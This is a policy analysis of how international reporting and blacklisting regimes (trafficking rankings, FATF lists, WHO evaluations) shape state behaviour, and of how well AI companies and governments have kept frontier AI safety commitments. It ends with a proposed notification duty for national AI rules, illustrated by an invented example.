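Kelley and Simmons checked for this in several ways. The State Department mostly included countries for which it had information and evidence of serious trafficking. Governments with bad ratings tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to pass laws. The results also held when the researchers excluded EU members or the report's first four years. In one case, however, the United States moved Jordan to the watch list to speed up a law that Jordan was already slowly preparing. The preferred models leave out the severity of trafficking in each country because including it broke one of the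 method's assumptions. In the model that included it, severity did not predict new laws.

American law ties the ratings to foreign aid, but the government has rarely cut aid because of them. Countries that received no American aid also passed laws more often once they were in the report. So a rating can affect governments without a material penalty, at least when it comes from a powerful state. In 2008, after the United States took Pakistan off the watch list, Pakistan's interior ministry said this had improved the country's stature and credited its own minister.

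### A blacklist and the money behind it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators rate countries' laws and how well they work in practice. FATF can put a country with enough failing marks on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper. For countries on the more serious list, FATF can call on other countries to take countermeasures.

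Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks make these blacklists effective. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, so banks treat listing as a sign of risk. They delay payments from listed countries, charge more or close accounts, and banks in those countries press their governments for reform. Morse finds that listing moved bank resources away from these countries and significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime.

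The timing fits this account. In a later talk, Morse said that fewer than 10 countries had such laws in 2001 and about 20 had strong ones in 2009, the year before the current lists began. Some six years later, more than 100 did. Countries may also have copied one another, and FATF told listed countries what to fix to get off the list, so it is not surprising that they passed the laws it wanted.

The financial part of the argument is weaker. Morse's estimate was that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, pointed out that it rested on only 10 countries, because the analysis dropped countries with gaps in their economic data. A later and fuller version of their reanalysis produced these results:

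| Analysis | Observations (one country in one quarter) | Estimated change in bank lending |
|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, repeated | 656 | −14% (significant) |
| Same countries, without economic controls | 656 | −14% (significant) |
| Many more countries, without controls | 2,680 | −3% (not significant) |
| Many more countries, with gaps in the controls filled by estimation | 2,500 | +5% (not significant) |

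The second row shows that the controls made little difference for the countries in Morse's sample. The result changed when the researchers added the other countries, and their third analysis is hard to reconcile with a 14 percent fall everywhere. They also extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method that deals better with policies starting at different times. They estimated a fall of about 9 percent, with a margin of error from a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. That range includes Morse's figure, so the new estimate does not refute it. With the same method, they found no significant effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid either.

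Other data suggest that some listed countries do lose business. A study of interbank payment records found that countries added to a grey list received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. This figure is based on the number of payments, so it doesn't show how much money was lost.

The reanalysis used interviews with people who work on customer checks to explain the missing effect. Interviewees said that large banks use many different lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so a list of countries adds little. One questionnaire that major banks designed for checking other banks has 107 questions, none about the FATF lists. But there were only seven interviews, and several were with companies that sell client data and have an interest in presenting it as more useful than a free list.

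Even if being listed does countries little harm, governments may pass laws because they expect it to do a lot. One official compared the prospect to "a gun to the head". This fits the simple model used earlier for reporting duties, in which a state acts on the loss it expects. The countries with most to lose may also reform before they are listed, so a study of listed countries would miss part of the threat's effect. But if governments overestimate the harm, the threat could weaken as more of them learn what listing does in practice.

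### What repetition adds

Governments rarely respond to a bad grade immediately. Kelley and Simmons found that a first demotion to the watch list or lower made no clear difference after one year. After two years, demoted countries were 1.7 times as likely to pass a law, and after three years 2.1 times. A single review of progress after one year would have missed most of this effect.

Morse's talk describes a similar delay in the Philippines. Bank lending changed little when FATF put the country on its grey list, but fell sharply as the country stayed there and FATF threatened to move it to a more serious list. This is only one country, and the growing threat may have mattered more than the passage of time.

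Repeated review may improve promises more than conduct. In a laboratory game modelled on the Paris Agreement, players chose a group target, announced pledges and then contributed money. Adding a review of the pledges raised targets and pledges more often than contributions, and any increase in contributions was small. Laboratory players have no voters or officials to push them, so governments might respond more to review. None of the studies of real governments compares repeated review with a single review.

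### Laws for show

The effects on trafficking and terrorist financing are changes in legislation, and a government can improve its rating by passing a law that it doesn't enforce.

Money laundering gives reason to worry that states may adopt the required laws without changing what banks do. According to *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024), 96 percent of states fully or largely comply with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records have shown banks helping customers hide money. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

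Kelley and Simmons reply that a law is often a necessary first step because police and prosecutors can't act without one, and that passing it raises expectations that they will act. FATF now rates how well a country's system works as well as the content of its laws. These points make it reasonable to count laws as progress, but they don't show that trafficking or terrorist financing has fallen.

Creamer and Simmons avoid this problem by measuring torture itself, but their study has more trouble with selection. The results for trafficking and terrorist financing may be clearer partly because a parliament can pass a law in a few months, while a police force may take years to change.

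A law passed to satisfy reviewers can also do harm. *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards* (Reimer, 2024), a guide for civil society groups, collects evidence that the standards have been misused.

### Which countries end up on a list

Critics say blacklists spare powerful states. FATF has listed 87 countries over the years, few of them in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) note in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that researchers have written little about the politics and biases of listing, although many people assume the process is infallible.

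One reply is that the lists include allies of the most powerful members. In the talk, Morse mentions Greece and the Philippines, both American allies, among the listed countries. FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey, an American ally and FATF member. The State Department has likewise given both allies and adversaries grades at every level.

But an ally of a powerful state is not necessarily powerful itself. A better test would take countries with equally bad evaluations and check whether the largest economies were less likely to be listed. The bank experiments suggest they might be, since banks in wealthy countries screened customers badly, yet most listed countries were poorer. The trafficking report has a more basic problem because one government chooses the standard and grades all the others. Governments that distrust the United States have less reason to accept its grades, and any state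 that tried to grade others' AI rules alone would face the same problem.

### Whether a score measures what matters

The Joint External Evaluation, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2016, scores how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Local experts first evaluate their own country, then an outside team that includes experts from peer countries visits and assesses it in 19 technical areas. The procedure resembles a graded peer review, and researchers had an unusual chance to compare the scores with what happened during COVID-19.

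*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes epidemics from pandemics. Earlier studies had found fewer deaths from communicable diseases in countries with higher scores. But COVID-19 then hit many countries hard, including some thought to be well prepared, which led researchers to question how informative the scores are about pandemics.

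Comparing scores directly with deaths can mislead, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and rich countries have older populations. Suppose the virus kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of younger ones. Country A is well prepared and only 30 percent of its people catch the virus, but a fifth of its population is over 65. Country B is badly prepared and 60 percent of its people catch the virus, but only 3 percent of its population is over 65. About 32 of every 10,000 people die in Country A and about 15 in Country B, although A controlled the virus far better. Poor countries also tend to record fewer of their deaths, which widens the apparent gap.

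Jain and colleagues adjusted for age, wealth, access to health care and health spending for this reason. Counting infections instead of deaths doesn't solve the problem, because a country with better laboratories finds more of its cases and can therefore appear to do worse. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, for example, compared scores with reported cases in 42 African countries during the first 120 days of each country's outbreak.

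Scores may also omit factors that decide the outcome. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* includes mistrust of scientific evidence among the weaknesses that left countries unprepared. Drawing on reviews of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, Federici similarly argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that financial-crime evaluators treat a country's governance problems as background rather than as one of the causes of poor results. Reviewers can confirm that a country has a laboratory or a reporting law much more easily than they can predict whether ministers will act on a warning.

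## How far AI commitments and AI reporting schemes have been kept so far

With AI, as with epidemics and money laundering, outsiders can check documents more easily than decisions. Most of the direct evidence therefore concerns companies, which promised to publish specific documents, while governments promised very little that outsiders could check. Of the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework by December 2025. But four of the leading signatories have weakened the most demanding part of the commitments, the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

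### Safety frameworks since the Seoul summit

The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework. Ten months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The other eight had fallen short. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none as of 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies.

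The deadline seems to have had an effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 were publishing frameworks, while Google DeepMind updated an older one. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, had covered only three frameworks, so these five make up more than half of the nine it has added since. The summit also offered publicity, but five companies would probably not have published at the same moment without a shared date. The next such test is the American accord's deadline of 31 December 2026.

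In China, signing made no visible difference. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments but had no framework when METR counted. The Future of Life Institute also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. Its reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety work. Pressure from a company's home government, customers and rivals may therefore matter more than its signature, although five companies are too few to be sure.

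A company's published framework may not contain what the company promised. METR's comparison covers three elements that are close to those in the Seoul text.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

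By December 2025, 60 percent of the signatories had kept their promise if any document counts, and 30 percent had if the document must include the main contents. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three main contents.

### Companies take back their pledges to pause

Even the 30 percent figure is too high. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. The institute did not grade the remaining two companies, G42 and Microsoft.

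Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each level required, and the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It released a third version on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company would now consider a pause in light of what competitors are doing.

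The other three companies moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has also backtracked. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general.

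Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that carries on, a form of the leakage problem in the bribery studies. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. On this view, the obstacle is that nobody can check whether rivals have stopped.

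But companies can also support a pause without giving anything up if its conditions are unlikely to be met. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments could test whether the companies are sincere by offering a workable way to check compliance and seeing which companies accept it.

It is difficult to prove that any of the four companies has broken the Seoul commitments, because each sets its own thresholds. A company could keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model reaches it. Most published thresholds are also not quantitative, so an outsider cannot tell when a model has crossed one. But the Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a framework that lets a company continue because its rivals have is hard to reconcile with it.

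Some frameworks also leave it unclear who would order a halt. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of senior executives, and they found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and it is one of the more direct ways to measure the risks the frameworks describe.

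Wildeford argued in 2025 that companies would take voluntary commitments seriously because backsliding could lead to public outrage and government action, as long as people were paying attention. So far, Anthropic has kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition of the index despite its retreat, and that is still the highest grade. An index covers many practices, so a company can weaken one important promise and still rank above rivals that promised less.

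The grades deserve some caution. Seven reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only their average. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an open letter against superintelligence, though they promised no government that they would do either. Some of the information about implementation comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. It is much easier to verify whether a company has signed a text or published a framework.

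### The White House commitments of 2023

Researchers have audited an earlier set of promises more systematically. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

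The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, following the original wording. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 combinations, or 76 percent. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50 percent expected if both had answered at random, with about as many positive answers as in the final scores.

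| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% |

The selection effect appears again in the gap between the first two groups, so the gap is weak evidence that early signatories took their promises more seriously. Six of the first seven were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, and those six averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, which is below the later group's average. Large developers already ran safety teams and published technical reports, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted these existing practices better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether any of them changed.

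A low score can also mean that a company did not disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, but a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Other scores are too high. The average for content labelling was 92 percent partly because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

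The White House set up no procedure for monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, after six months, companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment. A group of governments has since created a similar reporting scheme for another set of commitments.

### Reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Organisations answer a common set of questions every year, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. This is the closest existing AI arrangement to a notification system, except that companies do the reporting and participation is voluntary.

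Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reporting in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The form had 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, public information about models, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and wider social benefits. In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version, which keeps the seven themes but adds tick-box answers and has separate questions for those who develop models and those who only use them.

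The OECD's list of reports shows who has taken part. Each year's list includes one unnamed American report, which is almost certainly Google's, and the figures below count it as Google's.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations that had also filed in 2025 | – | 16 |
| From Seoul signatories | 5 | 5 |
| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
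| From France | 0 | 10 |

The total rose by 40 percent, but the number of frontier developers did not change. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, and Cohere replaced Amazon. The new participants included the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. A private school in South Korea has filed twice. Filing may be useful to these organisations, but their reports add no information about the most capable models.

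Government sponsorship probably explains much of the growth. Japan launched the process during its G7 presidency, and Japanese companies were the largest group in 2025. France held the presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, and French reports rose from zero to ten. The simpler form will have helped small companies everywhere, but France gained many more reports than any other country.

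Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies in the safety index had not filed in either year. The Future of Life Institute marks the Chinese companies as based outside the G7, but the scheme accepts some non-G7 organisations, and the Indian company Infosys has filed twice.

Promises to report were less reliable than the totals suggest. OECD (2026), which announced the new version, listed about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. By 19 November about 20 of them had filed. The other 35 or so, including Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank, may only be late. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now draw on those that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again, although the parent company of one had.

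Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the scheme's reporting form filed in the first round.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The link check is useful because many links in WTO trade facilitation notifications are broken. But the secretariat does not assess whether the answers are true. It can remove an organisation from its public list for not reporting in over a year, for giving inaccurate information or for acting contrary to its report. In the last two cases, an employee, a journalist or a competitor would probably have to discover the problem first.

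The first-round answers would have been hard to compare even if they were all true. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others because they referred readers to policies on their own websites, which a company can change after it files.

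The new form makes some comparisons possible. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* uses the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 to examine AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 26 organisations that built or used agents, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only 8 described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. Customers and regulators can now see that this practice is uncommon, which was hard to tell from the first round. The figures are still counts of what organisations claim, and a small consultancy counts as much as OpenAI.

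The scheme's clearest benefit so far is within the organisations that report. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed some of the people involved. They conclude that preparing a report can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring together scattered policies. The WTO official similarly remarked that trade policy reviews made government agencies talk to one another. The study is evidence that organisations that chose to take part learned from reporting, but it does not show that any of them released a safer model.

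### What governments have done about their own promises

A "Friends Group" of 57 countries supports the Hiroshima process, but the process's reporting form is for organisations that develop or use AI and does not cover what governments have done. The OECD has an index of countries' progress in implementing its general recommendation on AI. That recommendation is much broader than the summit texts, so a country could score well on the index without doing anything about frontier models.

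The easiest summit promise to follow is the one about government testing in the Bletchley chair's statement, which the United States backed. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the American AI Safety Institute access to their models. Its successor, CAISI, now has agreements with five companies, so the United States has partly implemented the promise.

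It is harder to establish whether testing happens early enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company in the index to give any information about this, and it disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. A model that can attack computer systems or help build its successor may be dangerous as soon as employees start using it, although most people who discuss such promises have in mind testing before public release.

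The other summit texts are too vague to score in this way. If researchers gave each Bletchley signatory a point for building "policies" to address AI risks, nearly every government with a national AI strategy would earn it. Two researchers disagreed on a quarter of their scores for the White House commitments, and they would presumably disagree more often about the summit declarations, which are all less specific.

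There is also no good group of countries for comparison. Most states with important AI companies signed the Bletchley declaration, so researchers would have to compare them with states that have little to regulate. The Paris statement seems to offer a better comparison because the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse it, but both run institutes that test frontier models, which few of the governments that endorsed it do. Signatures are therefore a poor guide to what governments do about severe risks. This doesn't mean that refusing to sign made the two countries more careful, since they had set up this work earlier and the Paris text was mainly about other things.

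### The first results of mandatory reporting

New laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but with different deadlines. California and New York set their deadlines in law, while the EU's are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute summarises all three sets of rules.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
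|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Not listed separately |
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

Duties to report AI incidents arise only when something goes wrong, so nobody can calculate a submission rate for them, just as nobody can for the duty to notify the WTO of draft regulations. If California received no reports in a year, it could not tell from that alone whether there had been no incidents, companies had not noticed them, or companies had decided that an event did not count. California also defines incidents fairly narrowly. For example, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

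Publication is easier to observe. The index links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines under American and European laws. Anthropic has published a separate document for these laws, with procedures for identifying incidents, assembling a response team and informing the authorities on time. Meta says it will, as appropriate, give authorities summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

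Other companies' procedures are less developed. Several months after California's law took effect, OpenAI indicated in the institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. This suggests that a law can be in force for some time before a company adds it to its own rules, but it is not evidence of a violation, because the legal duty applies regardless of internal policy. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

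Most of the Western developers have signed the EU code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show that it does so in another way. The public can infer little from a signature. Mistral, for example, had published no safety framework when the institute looked, though it may have given one to the European Commission privately.

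A legal duty to follow one's own framework could also encourage companies to promise less. California requires a large developer to comply with its published framework but lets the developer define its thresholds, as the extracts in METR's comparison show. A company that makes a strict pledge to pause could therefore be fined for breaking it, a risk it can avoid by not making the pledge. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic gave competition as its reason and the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company of its size. Still, Downs and colleagues would expect such a duty to lead companies to make easier promises.

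Mandatory reporting is older in China, where rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these duties are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. In the United States, members of the Frontier Model Forum have voluntarily agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had done so, but it did not disclose which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot assess the sharing.

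The most forceful government action in the institute's account used US export-control powers, not any of these schemes. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to a model from OpenAI. The export-control powers let the department act against a model directly, without waiting for a company to break a promise or miss a report.

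## A notification duty for national frontier AI rules

The EU and California already require developers to report serious AI incidents, but governments have no such duty towards one another. If a state raised the threshold at which its testing law applies, or exempted its largest developer, other states might find out from the press. The Council of Europe's treaty would not help much even once it is in force, because each party has two years after joining to submit its first report.

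### AI rules that already reach the WTO

A few governments have notified AI rules as technical regulations under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, notifications that explicitly address AI are "still limited". The report gives no total but cites three examples, from China, the EU and Kenya. Members have notified more rules on related products, such as cybersecurity certification, over the past four years.

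A summary of the same report on the website eTrade for all mentions 80 trade concerns focused on AI. That count must be very broad, because Lachmann found only 59 concerns about digital products of all kinds in four WTO bodies, and some of those concerns were about the same measure. The 80 probably include complaints about chips and other hardware.

China's concern about the EU AI Act is the best-documented concern about an AI rule. The EU notified its draft in November 2021, more than two years before it adopted the law. China's first statement made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's, and the final text kept a broad definition. China later stopped asking for the change. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its law and took little from China's suggestions. Early notice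 gave other governments plenty of time to comment, but little influence over a law that mattered a great deal to the EU.

### Why a trade test is the wrong test

The WTO requires states to notify a draft rule if it would significantly affect trade and departs from international standards. These conditions have little to do with danger. If a state abolished safety tests before release, foreign developers could enter its market more easily, so their trade ministries would have no reason to complain. Yet people anywhere could suffer if somebody misused a model released there.

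Committee questions also press only for looser rules. Members ask whether a rule restricts trade more than its purpose requires, but nobody has a commercial reason to ask whether it is strict enough. The narrower definition China requested would have brought fewer systems under the AI Act.

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, but most customers use frontier models as an online service. WTO members must notify some measures on services under a separate agreement, but the WTO reports that they rarely do. Each government judges for itself whether a services measure qualifies, and the information is spread across many agencies. 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, adds in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the agreement on technical barriers assumes goods stay the same, while AI systems keep changing.

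Governments could still use the WTO as a second channel. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) reports that the committee adopted guidelines in November 2026 for sharing information voluntarily through notifications. But the committee discussed 79 trade concerns at that meeting, and its delegates are trade officials. A safety duty needs its own trigger and a body whose delegates understand model testing.

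### What a state would notify, and when

A better trigger is any measure that changes which frontier models or developers must meet safety duties, or how strict those duties are. The state would not have to estimate the measure's effect on trade.

| What the state notifies | Deadline | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A draft law, rule or official guideline | 60 days before adoption | Weak evidence from WTO drafts |
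| A higher threshold or a new exemption | 60 days before adoption | The same evidence, and a judgement that loosening needs the most scrutiny |
| A lower threshold or other tightening | The day of adoption | Judgement, modelled on the WTO's exception for urgent rules |
| A serious incident, or an emergency order against a model | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Judgement, borrowed from domestic laws |
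| The state of enforcement | Once a year | Evidence that laws on paper can mislead |

The evidence for notifying rules while they are still drafts is weak, because the lower rate of disputes over drafts notified to the WTO could easily be due to chance. The filing record also gives some support, since an official who is already drafting a rule has its text, reasons and timetable at hand.

Guidelines belong on the list because much of a national regime can be set outside the statute itself. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls South Korea's AI Framework Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, the first fully implemented AI regime of its kind. The U.S. Commercial Service lists Korean guidelines on five subjects, including advanced AI safety and how to decide whether a system counts as high-impact. A ministry could change how the law applies in practice by rewriting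 one of these guidelines.

Governments may argue that guidelines are voluntary. The EU defended a cybersecurity standard this way when China questioned it, and the United States argued that a Chinese vehicle standard was compulsory in practice. To avoid such arguments, the duty should cover any text that a regulator accepts as proof of compliance, including the EU's code of practice.

The annual enforcement report is meant to show how a law is applied in practice. It would give the regulator's staff numbers, the number of models covered, the past year's incident reports and inspections, and any penalties. Other governments reading only the EU's AI Act, for example, would have overestimated how much supervision there was in the year before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for the most powerful models.

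Definitions of frontier AI will become outdated, which is a serious objection to writing one into an international text. Developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and a threshold set in training operations would then miss them even though no law had changed. The duty can partly avoid this problem by leaving the definition to each state and requiring notice whenever the state changes it. The annual report should also include a question about models below the threshold that worried the regulator. A state could still define frontier AI so narrowly that it has nothing to notify, but others could question the definition on record.

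### Making silence mean something

Most states have no frontier developer and few relevant rules, so the most common notification would be a nil notification, meaning the state has nothing to report. One written line or one spoken sentence at a meeting should be enough. Spoken statements resolved many missing reports in the WTO's agriculture committee, which is good evidence for making nil notifications this easy.

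For incidents, "none" is ambiguous. A government would need to choose one of three answers:

- No law requires developers to report incidents to us.
- A law requires it, and we received no reports.
- We received reports, but none was serious.

The first answer gives no information about safety, while the second is at least a little reassuring.

Small administrations need more than a short form. The WTO reports that, by the end of 2024, the least-developed countries had sent it 53.2 percent of the notifications they owed under the goods agreements. Training did little to improve subsidy notifications. The secretariat could probably help more by filling in a draft from public laws and asking the government to correct it. This is a judgement, since nobody has tested the approach on a large scale.

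Reading other states' notifications also takes work. Estonia's standards body, EVS, publishes WTO notifications on its website and takes comments from Estonian businesses and citizens for 40 days. A 60-day comment period leaves about 20 days to turn those comments into an official response. Estonia lists one contact person for the whole service, so a small country can take part, but a period much shorter than 60 days would shut out governments like Estonia's.

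When a government does not notify a measure, other states should be able to notify it themselves (counter-notification). The WTO's experience suggests that only large governments would use this much. All but one of the 47 digital concerns that Lachmann counted in the technical barriers committee involved China, the EU or the United States, and smaller developing countries hardly took part. The secretariat should therefore have the same power. It would first ask the government about the measure, wait 30 days, and then publish an entry marked as unconfirmed.

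Cassehgari Posada and colleagues propose that the WTO use the concerns members raise in committee to fill the gaps left by missing notifications. The same approach would work fairly well for published AI rules, but it would not uncover an exemption that a ministry granted by private letter unless someone leaked it.

Silence also has to cost something, and the founding text should set the cost, because WTO members that had already fallen behind were able to block penalties. A sequence for frontier AI could look like this:

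1. The secretariat sends a reminder when a report is 30 days late.
2. After 90 days it adds the state to a public list.
3. The state's ambassador explains the delay at the next meeting.
4. After a year the state loses access to the confidential parts of other states' notifications.

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery has used something close to the third step with Denmark. The fourth step is a judgement, although India's notification of its rice subsidies shows that a government may report an awkward fact when it benefits from doing so. Urgent warnings about incidents should still go to everyone, because a government can't protect its own people or anyone else from a danger it doesn't know about.

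The public list needs a fixed counting method. WTO committees differ in how they count the EU and its member states, according to the WTO's slides. For frontier AI, the EU could file once for EU law, and each member state only for its own rules. The secretariat should also count every state's filings the same number of months after each deadline.

### A threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27

The following example is invented. A state requires developers to test and report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its technology ministry wants to raise that threshold tenfold.

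| Field | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| State and contact | State A, Ministry of Technology, frontier models unit |
| Measure | Draft amendment to section 4 of the Frontier Models Act, full text attached |
| Type of change | Higher threshold (loosening) |
| Present rule | Developers test and report models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Proposed rule | The same duties apply only above 10^27 operations |
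| Reason | The unit has 14 staff and spends most of its time on models it considers low-risk |
| Models affected | 12 models from 5 developers are covered now; 3 models from 2 developers would remain |
| Evidence on risk | Of the 9 models that would drop out, 1 exceeded the ministry's warning level in hacking tests |
| Remaining safeguards | General product safety law, which has no testing duty |
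| Related promises | Bletchley declaration, Seoul ministerial statement |
| Information withheld | Names of developers and details of tests, as trade secrets |
| Timetable | Notified 1 October 2026; comments until 30 November; reply by 30 December; adoption no earlier than 15 January 2027 |

The reason, the evidence and the number of models affected are the most useful fields. If a notification gave only the old and new thresholds, another government could calculate that a developer may now use 9 × 10^26 operations, nine times the old limit, without telling anyone. It would not know how many models this exempts.

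Four questions arrive within the 60 days:

- A neighbouring state asks what will happen to the model that exceeded the warning level.
- A state without developers asks whether it will still hear about incidents involving the nine models, which its citizens use.
- Another regulator asks whether the count includes further training after a model is finished. If it doesn't, a developer could stop just below the threshold and do the rest later.
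- The secretariat asks why the ministry did not choose 3 × 10^26, if the problem is workload.

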